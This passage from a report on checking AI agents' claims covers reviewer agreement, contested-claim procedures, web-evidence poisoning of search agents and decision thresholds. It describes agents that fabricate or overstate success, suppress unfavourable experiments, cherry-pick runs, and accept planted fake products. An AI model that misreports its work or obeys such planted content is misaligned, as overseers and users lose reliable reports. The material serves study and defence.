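The solutions were again correct more often than they were adequately cited. The experts found adequate citations in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The June and October results shouldn't be combined into a single success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed.

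### How far human reviewers agree

The June referees agreed well on correctness. On ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1, one referee asked for minor revisions and another called the answer essentially flawless. The referees debated whether to reject its answer to problem 8 or ask for major revisions, because they believed a missing step was probably true but could not easily prove it. Neither disagreement affected whether the answer passed. The editors' summaries describe no answer that some referees passed and others failed.

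Referees elsewhere may agree less, because these ones worked in the same building over two days, could ask one another to clarify mathematical points, and had a rule for borderline cases. They also had a narrower question to answer, which was whether a proof was right or easily repaired. The fifteen raters of intelligence reports, whose individual scores were unreliable, had to judge general standards of reasoning.

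There was less agreement about quality. Referees disagreed about which answer to problem 7 was closest to what a mathematician would write. An answer could also pass with faults that a journal wouldn't accept. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 2 copied Schwartz's terminology and labels without citing him, which would probably have led to immediate rejection if a person had submitted it. The organisers passed it because they had told referees not to fail a correct, comprehensible proof for bad writing or citations. October's separate scores show when an answer has such faults, which a record marked only "reviewed and passed" would not.

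### AI models as reviewers

The newest results for AI reviewers are encouraging, at least on problems with a known marking standard. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive models graded 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems without seeing the marking schemes. Experts had passed 94 of the proofs. Each model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.61 and 0.73, and the grading cost $2.74 in total.

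Raw agreement would have been misleading here because the experts failed most of the proofs. A judge that failed every proof without reading it would have agreed with them 78% of the time, but its kappa would have been 0, which means agreement no better than chance.

Users can make a panel of AI judges stricter by requiring a unanimous vote. The published rates imply these numbers:

| Rule for passing a proof | Passed, of the 94 that experts passed | Passed, of the 341 that experts failed |
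|---|---|---|
| At least two of three models approve | 77 | 21 |
| All three models approve | 55 | 7 |

Requiring unanimity prevented two thirds of the wrong acceptances but also caused another 22 good proofs to be rejected. That might be a sensible trade if a person will look at the rejected proofs anyway, but it would be a poor one if nobody will read them.

Choosing the best judge is harder than choosing a voting rule. On another set of competition proofs, Gemma fell from best of the same three models to worst, and DeepSeek rose from worst to best. Mathematics results would be a much less reliable guide for choosing a model to review a company's customer-service agents than for choosing one to review other proofs.

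The software around a model also affects how well it checks work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares five verifiers, which are systems that use a language model to check work. When all five used GPT-5.6 Sol, their F1 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.96. F1 falls both when a verifier misses cases and when it raises false alarms. Replacing Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna lowered the best verifier's score from 0.96 to 0.91 and its cost from $298 to $8. Saying that an AI reviewed a claim is therefore a poor description of the check unless it also names the verifier.

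People who audit AI judges tend to find them mostly right. In *ComBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level combinatorics, human auditors accepted 45 of 50 decisions by an AI judge. But the auditors assessed the judge's reasons as well as its score, so they knew its verdict, and accepting a plausible verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently. A blind comparison would probably find less than 90% agreement.

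Research proofs are a harder test for AI reviewers, and few refereed ones are available. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of the June answers from First Proof, and the referees had found 13 of them flawed and three correct. A grader that rejected everything would get 81% right, and a single mistake about a correct proof would change the acceptance rate for correct proofs by about 33 percentage points. We need many more refereed research proofs to measure how often AI reviewers judge them correctly.

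Some AI grading checks only the final result, not the proof behind it. The developers of Ansatz, another system for mathematical research, ran it on the October problems and had a second language model compare the results with the published answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) calls these grades "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews". A system that reached the right answer through a wrong proof would still get credit.

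An AI reviewer also has to be independent of the claimant. OpenAI had its unreleased model and ChatGPT go back and forth over the February proofs, partly for verification. The studies of correlated mistakes suggest that two models from one developer may well share errors. Persuasive wording is a separate risk, as it was for Advani's AI judges.

AI reviewers can help identify which cases need a second human expert. In *ProofLoom* (2026), a human expert and GPT-5.6 Sol independently rate the same anonymised Lean proof from 1 to 7. If they disagree, a second expert examines the evidence and both sets of reasons, then decides the rating. Serious faults limit the rating however good the rest of the proof is. For example, a proof that assumes its central step can get at most 5, and one that reaches the wrong conclusion can get at most 3. This process saves expert time, but it misses mistakes that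 the first expert and the model both make, because the second expert reviews only disagreements. Sending the second expert a random sample of agreed cases would show how often this happens.

### Whether review belongs above reproduction

Independent review comes last in this report's list of levels, and there is a reasonable case for treating it as the highest. A reviewer can ask any question about a claim, including whether someone should rerun the work behind it. Some claims, such as "ready for production", also need a judgment that no rerun can provide.

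Review should not rank above reproduction, because a reviewed claim is not always as well supported as a reproduced one. A database engineer could read the storage agent's method and find nothing wrong with it, without learning that the routine needs a 6-gigabyte table that exists only on the agent's machine. A colleague with less expertise would discover this by running the routine on another machine. Reviewers of a written report can rarely tell whether the author really obtained the figures in it. Experts also make mistakes, as with OpenAI's answer to problem 2.

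Reproduction doesn't rank above review either. The Markov chain would have passed every rerun and still failed to answer the question. It makes more sense to put the two side by side and record them separately, because they catch different faults. (In pure mathematics the difference is smaller. A referee who works through every line of a proof is both repeating the argument and judging it. Even there, Lean can take over the repetition but can't decide whether the theorem is the one people wanted.)

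Mechanical checks should normally come before a full expert review, because expert attention is usually scarcer than computing time and would be wasted on sign errors that a program could find. Nine mathematicians reviewed the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture that OpenAI's model produced in May 2026. At First Proof's rate of two or three referees per answer, OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would need between 1,444 and 2,166 reports.

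A reviewer should look briefly at the question even earlier. An expert could have rejected the Markov chain within minutes, before anyone wrote a program to test it. For the storage routine, the company might first ask an engineer whether 30% is the right comparison, then have a colleague run the routine on a fresh machine, and only then ask for a full review. The record could read: "The saving was reproduced on a fresh copy. An engineer outside the project has approved the comparison but has not examined the code."

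## Handling suspicious and contradictory claims

A claim can come into doubt after people have started to rely on it. Suppose the storage agent has reported that the archive is 30% smaller and that every record is intact, and the company plans to delete the uncompressed originals on Friday. On Wednesday a second agent, which prepares customer statements, can't open 400 of the compressed records and reports that they are damaged. The company has two days to find out why the reports conflict.

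### What should raise suspicion

A conflict between two claims is the plainest reason to investigate. A conflict between a claim and the log is usually more serious, since the agent doesn't write the log. Other warning signs are easier to overlook:

- The result is too good for the method. JPEG photographs are already compressed, so if a general-purpose routine shrinks a folder of them by 30%, it may well have dropped some files.
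- A record is missing. If an agent reports that it compared every file and the log shows no comparison, either the log is incomplete or the comparison never happened.
- Supposedly separate sources use identical wording.
- The story changes without new evidence. An agent first reports that it tested every record, then answers a follow-up question by saying that it tested a sample. (A correction that comes with a new test result is a good sign.)

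Checking for identical wording across sources catches only careless copying. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted web pages about invented products to see whether search agents would recommend them. Repeated phrases in their early drafts made the coordination easier to notice, so they worded the shared claim differently on each page.

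All these warning signs can have innocent explanations, so they justify only a check. Two honest authors may quote the same press release, and a tool may fail to log what it did. Most of the conference papers that a program flagged for untraceable references turned out to contain no invented references.

### A procedure for suspect claims

No accepted procedure exists for agents' claims. A sensible one puts the steps that prevent irreversible damage first:

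1. Stop the actions that depend on the claim. The company postpones Friday's deletion.
2. Preserve the records. Someone copies both agents' logs, the compressed files and the current version of the routine to a place that neither agent can change. This has to happen before anyone asks the agents about the problem, because an agent that tries to repair an error may overwrite the evidence of it.
3. Split the claim. Nobody disputes the 30% saving, only that every record is intact. The second agent's report also contains two claims, that it failed to open 400 records and that the records are damaged.
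4. Go to the most direct evidence. A colleague unpacks the 400 records and compares them with the originals, which is an end-state check, instead of asking the agents which of them is right.
5. Have someone independent recheck it. An engineer writes her own comparison and runs it on the same records and on a random sample of the others, in case the problem extends beyond the 400.
6. Assign a status to each claim and write down the reason.
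7. Correct whatever relied on a claim that failed.

In this example, the comparison shows that 380 of the 400 records match the originals exactly. The second agent's software can't read an old date format, so it would have failed on the originals too. The other 20 records are cut off halfway. The company would have been wrong to believe either agent, because the first said every record was intact and the second was wrong about most of the damage.

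Until the comparison was finished, "every record is intact" was a contested claim, meaning that there was serious evidence on both sides. An entry should give this status as well as the evidence level, because a claim can be independently reproduced and still contested, like the results of the 242 ICML papers on which independent teams disagreed. A reader couldn't tell from a lowered rating alone, such as the one GRADE gives for inconsistency, that there is a dispute. A useful entry includes the evidence on each side, the name of the person who will resolve the conflict, and the actions that are on hold. An objection without evidence shouldn't be enough to make a claim contested, or any agent could block any decision by objecting.

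The last step is for the company to find everything that used the false claim. This step is probably the easiest to neglect, because the immediate problem is over by then. The affected items might include the deletion order, an email to the auditors, and a line in the storage agent's notes that describes the archive as verified. A forecast of storage costs used only the 30% figure, so it doesn't need to change. Agents' claims can depend on one another, as OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts did, and these links are hard to find afterwards unless each claim's record lists the claims it depends on.

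A conclusion that relied on a false claim may still be true, but it has lost some of its support, and someone has to judge whether the rest is enough. The false claim should stay in the record with the correction attached. If the company deletes it, an agent that saved the original sentence may repeat it later, with nothing in the record to contradict it.

### FactReview's rules

Assigning a status needs fixed rules, or the result will depend on who assigns it. *FactReview*, the system for reviewing research papers, first appeared in April 2026, and its October version sets out such rules in detail. The system splits a paper into claims and checks each one against the literature, the paper's derivations and experiments, and sometimes the results of running its code. It then gives every claim one of these statuses:

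| Status | When a claim gets it | What the report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence is sufficient and covers the whole claim | The evidence |
| Unverified | There is too little evidence for any other status | The materials that are missing |
| Questioned | Evidence raises a specific concern that the authors might resolve, or the two sides are equally strong | A question for the authors |
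| Flawed | Evidence shows an error or contradiction that no reasonable explanation would remove | The problem, stated directly |

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the report lists both sides for a human reviewer to weigh. "Questioned" covers contested claims, as well as any claim with at least one well-founded concern against it.

One of the papers described a program that generates 3D city scenes from text instructions. FactReview ran the code on the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene, so the text apparently made no difference. FactReview also measured an image quality score, where lower is better, of about 391, while the paper had reported 369. It marked both claims as Questioned. "Flawed" may be too strong for the first, because the authors could still have an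 explanation, for example that they had released the wrong version of their code.

A setting called the gate determines how much supporting evidence a claim needs. If $m$ checks apply to a claim and $n$ of them find sufficient support, the claim can be Supported when

$$n \ge 1 \text{ (Lenient)}, \qquad n \ge \lceil 2m/3 \rceil \text{ (Moderate)}, \qquad n = m \text{ (Strict)}.$$

At every setting, a claim cannot be rated Supported if it has an unresolved contradiction, however many checks it has passed, or if the evidence covers only part of it. This rule is also sound for agents' reports, because a test that shows lost data still matters when nineteen others pass.

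The developers tested the system on 300 papers. Coverage is the share of claims human annotators considered well-supported that the system also marked as Supported. The false-support rate is the share of claims the annotators considered Questioned or Flawed that the system marked as Supported.

| Gate | Passing checks needed if four apply | Coverage | False support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 | 84.7% | 10.4% |
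| Moderate | 3 | 77.6% | 6.8% |
| Strict | 4 | Lower than Moderate | Lower than Moderate |

The developers show the Strict results in a chart but don't state the figures. OpenAI's Codex, given the same instructions, had 81.7% coverage and 15.3% false support, so even the Lenient setting did better on both measures.

The percentages understate the difference between Lenient and Moderate. The annotators found 4,033 claims well supported and 3,050 Questioned or Flawed, so moving from Moderate to Lenient accepts about 286 more good claims and about 110 more bad ones. Excluding claims the annotators considered Unverified, more than a quarter of the additional claims are bad, compared with about 6% of those that pass at Moderate. The Lenient setting might be acceptable for choosing what to read next, but not for deciding what to delete.

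Language models judge whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and an ordinary program then applies the rules. When the developers let a language model apply the same rules to the same evidence, false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. Anyone who grades agents' claims could easily copy this part of the design.

These results come from the system's own developers. The annotators started from claims that FactReview's software had extracted, which may have favoured it, though they could add and remove claims. The right status is also often debatable. Two annotators who independently judged 500 claims agreed on 82.6% of them.

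### When many sources are one source

If five more agents had read about the 400 damaged records and repeated it, the company would have had six reports and no more evidence than before. A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of all products are good, and that a reviewer who tests a product recommends 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A single recommendation makes it 80% likely that a product is good. If three reviewers test it separately and all recommend it, the probability is

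$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 98\%.$$

But if the second and third reviewers copied the first, all three would agree whatever the first had found, so the probability stays at 80%. A reviewer who copied the recommendation but would have dropped it after finding a fault adds some evidence, though less than a separate test would.

A checker should count the origins of a claim rather than the pages or agents that repeat it. For each source, the checker traces the information back as far as possible. If the checker can't trace the origins, it is safer to treat the sources as one until someone finds a second origin.

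Search agents seem to follow only part of this rule. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren et al., 2026) planted false pages in the search results of 13 models and measured how often the final answer recommended the attacker's product. Repeating the same source made no difference, but the attacks succeeded more often as the number of apparently different sources grew. On average, a single official-looking page succeeded in 14.2% of cases, and three seemingly independent pages that agreed succeeded in 24.8%. The most effective attack, at 37.2%, also used three pages: an official-looking one, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both. These citations were visible, so an agent could have worked out that the pages had a common origin.

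Bi and colleagues ran a similar test that also recorded what the agents did before they answered. They cite a case from March 2026, when a televised consumer investigation in China invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

The benchmark uses 154 invented brands of everyday products, such as sunscreen and power banks, and mixes 770 planted pages into a collection of 72,039 real ones. The planted pages come in three versions, with the same number of pages in each. The first simply asserts the false claim in a post, the second places it in a plausible guide or ranking, and the third adds ratings, certificates and user feedback spread over several pages. Ten models answered 120 questions with each version. Search results showed only titles, addresses and dates, so the models had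 to open a page to read it. Each model worked once with ordinary instructions and once with a warning to distrust unfamiliar brands and look for independent evidence.

The table shows how often five of the models endorsed an invented brand after they encountered it on a planted page. Even calling the brand "worth considering" counted as an endorsement.

| Model | Instructions | Bare assertion | Plausible context | Apparent corroboration |
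|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ordinary | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| | With warning | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| | With warning | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | Ordinary | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| | With warning | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Ordinary | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| | With warning | 25.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Ordinary | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% |
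| | With warning | 54.7% | 51.7% | 46.8% |

The warning helped Kimi-K3 a great deal and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly at all. Across all ten models, the rate with the warning rose from 28.6% for bare assertions to 38.6% for apparent corroboration, although individual models didn't always find the more elaborate pages more convincing. The models also became worse at recognising what was wrong with the evidence. Without the warning, their average score for this fell from 1.02 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap.

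Agents searched for independent evidence about a brand and opened a new, genuine page in only about 2% of runs with ordinary instructions and 17% with the warning. The 17% was the same for all three versions of the planted pages, so less checking doesn't explain why agents did worse against the third version. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads an agent to abandon a brand it has already accepted, but they have very few runs to go on. With the warning, agents visibly accepted a brand and then found independent evidence in only 23 runs, and they dropped the brand in 17 of those. The bigger problem may be that agents so seldom find independent evidence after accepting a brand.

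Making models more suspicious also has drawbacks. The warning increased token use by about a quarter on average and made all ten models' answers slightly less useful. In a smaller test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every planted product in the main test, rejected the real agent software OpenClaw in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had planted anything. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem, accepting invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several planted pages agreed. A company that tests its agents only on false claims would not find out whether they also reject true ones.

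### Error, carelessness and fabrication

An agent that recommends Apollo-9 has passed on someone else's invention. That is a different fault from inventing a product itself, even if the sentence the user reads is identical. With people, the difference between a mistake and a lie is one of intent, which nobody can observe in an agent. A more workable test is what evidence the agent had when it made the claim:

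| Cause | Evidence the agent had | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Reasonable grounds for the claim | A tool returned "success" for a file that it had damaged |
| Carelessness | Some evidence, but too little for the claim | The agent counted the records and reported that all of them were intact |
| Fabrication | None, or evidence against the claim | The agent reported passing tests, and the log shows that no test ran |

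According to its log, the storage agent compared only the number of records before and after compression, so its claim that every record was intact was careless.

Some cases are borderline. If an agent opens a tenth of the files and claims a full review, its own records contradict the claim, so the table classifies it as fabrication. The agent might only have lost track of what it had read, but the stricter label is safer for someone deciding what to recheck. If the log is missing, the cause should stay undetermined even if the agent offers an explanation, because that explanation is also an unverified claim.

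### Trusting the agent after a false claim

Once one claim has turned out to be false, the company also has to decide what to do about the agent's other claims. Suppose that 10% of agents are fabricators, 40% of whose claims are false, and that the other 90% make false claims 5% of the time. Before any check, the expected share of false claims is

$$0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 8.5\%.$$

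Now someone checks one claim and finds that it is false. The probability that the agent is a fabricator becomes

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.040}{0.085} \approx 47\%,$$

and the chance that its next claim is false is

$$0.47 \times 0.40 + 0.53 \times 0.05 \approx 21\%.$$

After one false claim, every other claim by this agent is about two and a half times as likely to be false as before. The agent is still slightly more likely not to be a fabricator than to be one. This result depends heavily on the assumed share of fabricators. If only 1% of agents were fabricators, one false claim would raise the probability that this agent is one to just 7.5%.

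Other checks change the picture just as much:

| Results of all checks so far | Probability of a fabricator | Chance that the next claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8.5% |
| One false | 47% | 21% |
| Two false | 88% | 36% |
| One false, five true | 8% | 8% |
| One false, twenty true | Under 0.1% | 5% |

The last row should reassure the manager whose agent had twenty true reports, if someone checked them. But that row applies only if a fabricator's false claims are spread evenly over all its reports. If an agent fabricates only when a task is long and tedious, twenty true reports about short tasks are very weak evidence that its reports about long ones are true.

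The two views of how far to extend the distrust differ on this assumption. The case for discounting all the agent's claims is that they come from the same model with the same training. If training rewarded reports that merely looked successful, there is no reason the effect should stop at one kind of task. The company also can't be sure where one kind of claim ends and another begins, and the harm from acting on a false claim usually outweighs the effort of checking a few more.

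The case for discounting only claims of the same kind is that agents' error rates differ by kind of claim. Advani's customer-service agents claimed success after a failure far more often on retail tasks than on telecom tasks, and Kosmos was much more accurate in its data analyses than in its syntheses. Rejecting all of Kosmos's results because of one bad synthesis would mostly discard good results.

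When an agent makes a false claim, the cause seems the best guide to which other claims to doubt. After an honest error, it makes sense to recheck whatever relied on the same tool or source, including claims by other agents. If the agent was careless, it makes sense to recheck claims that rest on the same kind of inadequate test. Only fabrication justifies discounting all of the agent's claims, because an agent that made one claim without the evidence it implied could do so on any subject.

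Even then, the discount applies only to claims that depend on the agent's word. If a colleague reproduced a result on a fresh machine, that result keeps its level even though the agent made a false claim elsewhere. The Admiralty code rates the source and the information separately for much the same reason. Referenced claims depend partly on the agent's word. A log that the agent couldn't edit is as good as before, but extracts that the agent chose, or notes that it wrote, should be checked again.

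The distrust should also extend further than it would with a person, because a second copy of the same model with the same instructions is likely to have the same fault. If the company runs the storage agent on three other archives, it should compare the records there too before any originals are deleted. The company can still accept the 30% saving, because a colleague has measured it.

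## How much weight each level should carry in a decision

A colleague has measured the 30% saving, so the company can include it in a budget. Deleting the original files is a bigger decision, because nobody can undo it if the compressed copies are damaged. How much checking the company needs before deletion depends on how much each check raises the probability that the data is intact, and on how much the company would lose if it isn't.

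### From a check to a probability

Go back to the moment when the agent had just finished its routine and nobody had reported a damaged record. The claim is that the routine loses no data. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a passed check on the probability of such a claim. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Even odds are 1, and odds of 4 correspond to a probability of 80%. The rule is

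$$\text{odds after the check} = \text{odds before the check} \times \frac{P(\text{pass if true})}{P(\text{pass if false})}.$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how much more often a check passes when the claim is true than when it is false. A check that passes everything has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that half of all routines like this one lose no data, so the claim starts at even odds. The pass rates below are invented. In the first row, the check is the agent's own report, and the claim passes if the agent reports success. In the second, somebody opens the agent's log and finds the file comparison the agent mentioned. In the third, a colleague repeats the comparison on a fresh copy.

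| Check | Passes if true | Passes if false | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Reference check | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 84% |
| Independent reproduction | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 93 | 99% |

Each pair of rates applies only to claims that have passed the earlier checks. The 0.05 in the last row means that one in twenty of the false claims that passed the reference check would also pass the reproduction. The remaining false claims are often the hardest to catch, so a rate measured on ordinary mistakes can make a later check look better than it is. This would happen, for example, if both checks missed altered timestamps.

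Now suppose a second copy of the same model does the reproduction. Given the evidence that models share errors, the copy might pass 40% of the remaining false claims instead of 5%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 18 to 2.25, and the final probability that the claim is true falls from 99% to 92%. This makes the claim more than seven times as likely to be false.

A failed check also has a likelihood ratio. The independent reproduction would fail for 10% of true claims and 95% of false ones, so a failure would lower the probability that the claim is true from 84% to about 35%. It wouldn't prove the claim false, because colleagues make mistakes too.

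Published results give some likelihood ratios. The ratio was about 11 for FactReview's Moderate setting. For the three inexpensive models that graded competition proofs, it was about 13 when two had to approve and more than 28 when all three did. These figures are specific to those tests, but they suggest that a good check can be much stronger evidence than an agent's word.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), an automatic tool matched the researchers' verdicts 71% of the time, and the study's participants matched them 76% of the time. Both almost always agreed with the researchers about claims that had proved correct, but they agreed much less often about the rest. Someone deciding whether to trust a pass needs to know how often the check passes false claims, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that.

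### How sure is sure enough

Let $p$ be the probability that the data is intact. If it is, deleting the originals brings a benefit $B$, the storage cost saved. If it isn't, the company suffers a loss $L$. On average, deleting is better than keeping when

$$pB > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L+B}.$$

Doctors have used the same rule since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't.

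If losing data would cost 19 times as much as deletion saves, so that $L = 19B$, the company needs a probability above 19/20, or 95%, to justify deletion. Only the independent reproduction exceeds that threshold. The agent's word gives 62%, the reference check 84%, and the reproduction by a copy of the same model 92%.

The rule is equivalent to requiring odds greater than $L/B$. The odds in the table are therefore the limits on the loss worth risking at each stage, as a multiple of the benefit. The limit is 1.6 times the benefit on the agent's word alone, about 5 times after the reference check, and 93 times after the independent reproduction. The agent's word might be enough for trying the routine on new files while keeping the originals.

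The required level therefore depends as much on the action as on the claim. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a customer's address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, even though the stored address is equally reliable in both cases.

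Waiting for stronger evidence is sometimes more dangerous than acting. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, with chemotherapy, for which they want to be nearly certain. An agent's warning that the nightly backups have stopped is more like the malaria case. If acting on a true warning prevents 20 times as much harm as acting on a false one causes, it makes sense to act at any probability above 5%, so an unverified claim is enough.

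A company can also lower the bar by making the action reversible. Suppose it moves the originals to cheap storage for three months instead of deleting them. It saves a little less, but it can restore any damaged records. If this reduces the possible loss from 19 times the benefit to 4 times, the bar drops from 95% to 80%, and the reference check is enough. This works only if someone is likely to notice the damage within three months, because the records can't be restored after the backup expires.

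The hardest number to choose is usually $L$. Lost records would harm customers as well as the company, and a company that counts only its own costs will require too little evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend documenting and auditing losses that people set by hand, because a wrong figure changes what the agent is allowed to do without warning.

### When another check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. In an example from the National Academies Press, an abnormal exercise test would put a patient's probability of heart disease at 98%, and a normal one would put it at 76%. If the doctor would treat the patient at either probability, the test result won't change the treatment.

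Suppose that deletion saves $1,000 and that the storage claim has passed the reference check, so it has an 84% probability of being true. The last column shows the most the company should pay for an independent reproduction.

| Loss if data is missing | Probability needed | Decision without the reproduction | Value of the reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 17% | Delete | Nothing |
| $1,000 | 50% | Delete | $70 |
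| $19,000 | 95% | Keep | $600 |
| $100,000 | 99.0% | Keep | Nothing |

In the first row, even a failed reproduction would leave the probability at 35%, so the company would delete the files anyway. In the third row, the claim has a 75% chance of being true and passing, which is worth $754 on average, and a 0.8% chance of being false and passing, which costs $154 on average, for a net gain of $600.

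In the last row, a passed reproduction would raise the probability only to 98.9%, just below the 99.0% that the company needs, so the company should keep the files or find a better check. For the same reason, a reproduction by a copy of the agent's own model would be worth nothing in the third row, even if it were free.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes the same three choices for doctors, who can withhold treatment, test first, or treat without testing. Two thresholds separate these choices, and they depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

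Two checks can be worth running together even if neither could change the decision alone. Wang and colleagues found this with AMV-Guard, a program that decides whether an agent should act on a remembered fact, check it first, or decline. When AMV-Guard considered only one check at a time, it allowed 17% of the safe actions. When it could also consider pairs of checks, it allowed all of the safe actions. It approved no harmful actions in either case.

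They also compared AMV-Guard with a policy of running every available check. That policy still let the agent take harmful actions in 24% of cases, presumably because some facts had no check and some checks were wrong. AMV-Guard allowed no harmful actions and spent 38% less on checking, but the agent carried out an approved action in 44% of cases, compared with 63% under the check-everything policy. In a second simulated environment, AMV-Guard allowed harmful actions in 8% of cases, and the agent completed 28% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% when it never checked anything. The agent got less done under AMV-Guard in both of these comparisons. The simulations also count only the harms that their designers included.

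For a permanent checking system, the average result over many tasks matters more than any one decision. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) divides the value of such a system into three parts, which come to roughly

$$\text{net value} = V \times \Delta S + L \times \Delta F - \Delta C,$$

where $V$ is the value of a correctly completed task, $L$ the loss from a failure that passes as a success, $\Delta S$ the increase in correct completions, $\Delta F$ the reduction in false passes and $\Delta C$ the added cost. A system that completes slightly fewer tasks can still be worth having if it prevents enough expensive false passes.

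### What checks cost

Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) lists checks for work by agents that modernise old business software, with a rough cost for building each one. These are some of the checks for new code:

| Check | Cost to build | Who performs it | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code compiles and runs | Free, apart from tokens | Tools and AI | The bare minimum |
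| Unit tests pass | Low | Tools | The code is correct on the paths tested |
| Old and new systems give identical results on realistic data | Medium | Tools and a person | The code handles the real range of inputs |
| Critical business processes work from start to finish | High | Tools and a person | The parts work together |
| The new system matches the old one on live traffic | High, plus running costs | Tools and a person | The code handles today's workload |

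For the storage routine, the third row is the closest match to an independent reproduction. It takes more effort than a unit test but much less than running two systems side by side for weeks. The article calls the list an opinionated view, and its effort labels aren't measurements. The labels describe the work of building a check. A comparison program that takes a week to write may take minutes to run on the next archive, so each claim takes less work to check when agents do similar tasks repeatedly.

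Expert time doesn't become cheaper that way. For documentation an agent has extracted from old code, the article rates an expert's review of one module as low-cost, and a review of every business rule, or a representative sample of them, as high-cost.

Quick human checks can also provide almost no evidence. In one project the article describes, an agent took five minutes to write more than 2,500 words about one module. The customer's experts looked over the first 10 to 20 lines and said it looked good. But the model usually gets the easily checked parts right, so those lines would probably have passed whether or not the rest was correct. The check therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The author suggests asking the experts to confirm or correct each rule in a list of the extracted rules, which takes the same time and produces a result people can act on.

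*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a university tutor who checked AI-generated podcasts, question lists and study guides against the lecturer's documents. By the tutor's own estimate, each weekly set took about 30 minutes, mostly for checking, and the five sets that covered half of the course took about 2.5 hours. The time depended on the amount of material, so 300 students would have needed no more checking than 85. A claim that many people will rely on is therefore a good candidate for a time-consuming check.

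### The best of many attempts

All these calculations start from the odds, before the first check, that the claim is true. Those odds are lower if the agent tried many times and reported only the attempt that passed.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for answers that pass an imperfect check:

$$\text{false share of passes} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\rho},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of all attempts that are right, $\epsilon$ is the share of wrong attempts that pass, and $\rho$ is the share of all attempts that pass. Take a check that passes 90% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones. If half of an agent's attempts at a task are right, about 5% of the passing answers are false. If only one attempt in a hundred is right, about 85% of them are.

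The check is the same in both cases, but the difficulty of the task differs, and the number of attempts is a clue to it. A task that an agent passes only after twenty attempts is probably harder than one it passes on the first. When experts graded passing answers in the same study, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in code. It also added a penalty for each false pass, and if that penalty is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

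Repeating the same check on the winning attempt helps less than one might hope. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that repeated verdicts on one answer aren't independent, so whatever misled the checker once may well mislead it again.

Selection also distorts experimental results. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a test in which a supervisor tells an AI system to report one significant result, with a p-value of 0.031, and suppress eleven other experiments. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong when there is no real effect. For a single experiment it is 3.1%, but among twelve independent experiments with no real effects, the chance of at least one such result is

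$$1 - (1-0.031)^{12} \approx 31\%.$$

A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of experiments. That gives 0.0042, and the result is no longer significant.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent helping staff analyse product experiments sometimes recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days. Analysts' limited time used to restrict how many comparisons they could try, but an agent can run another with almost no extra analyst time. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test in which research agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after evaluators removed the selection that went beyond the rules.

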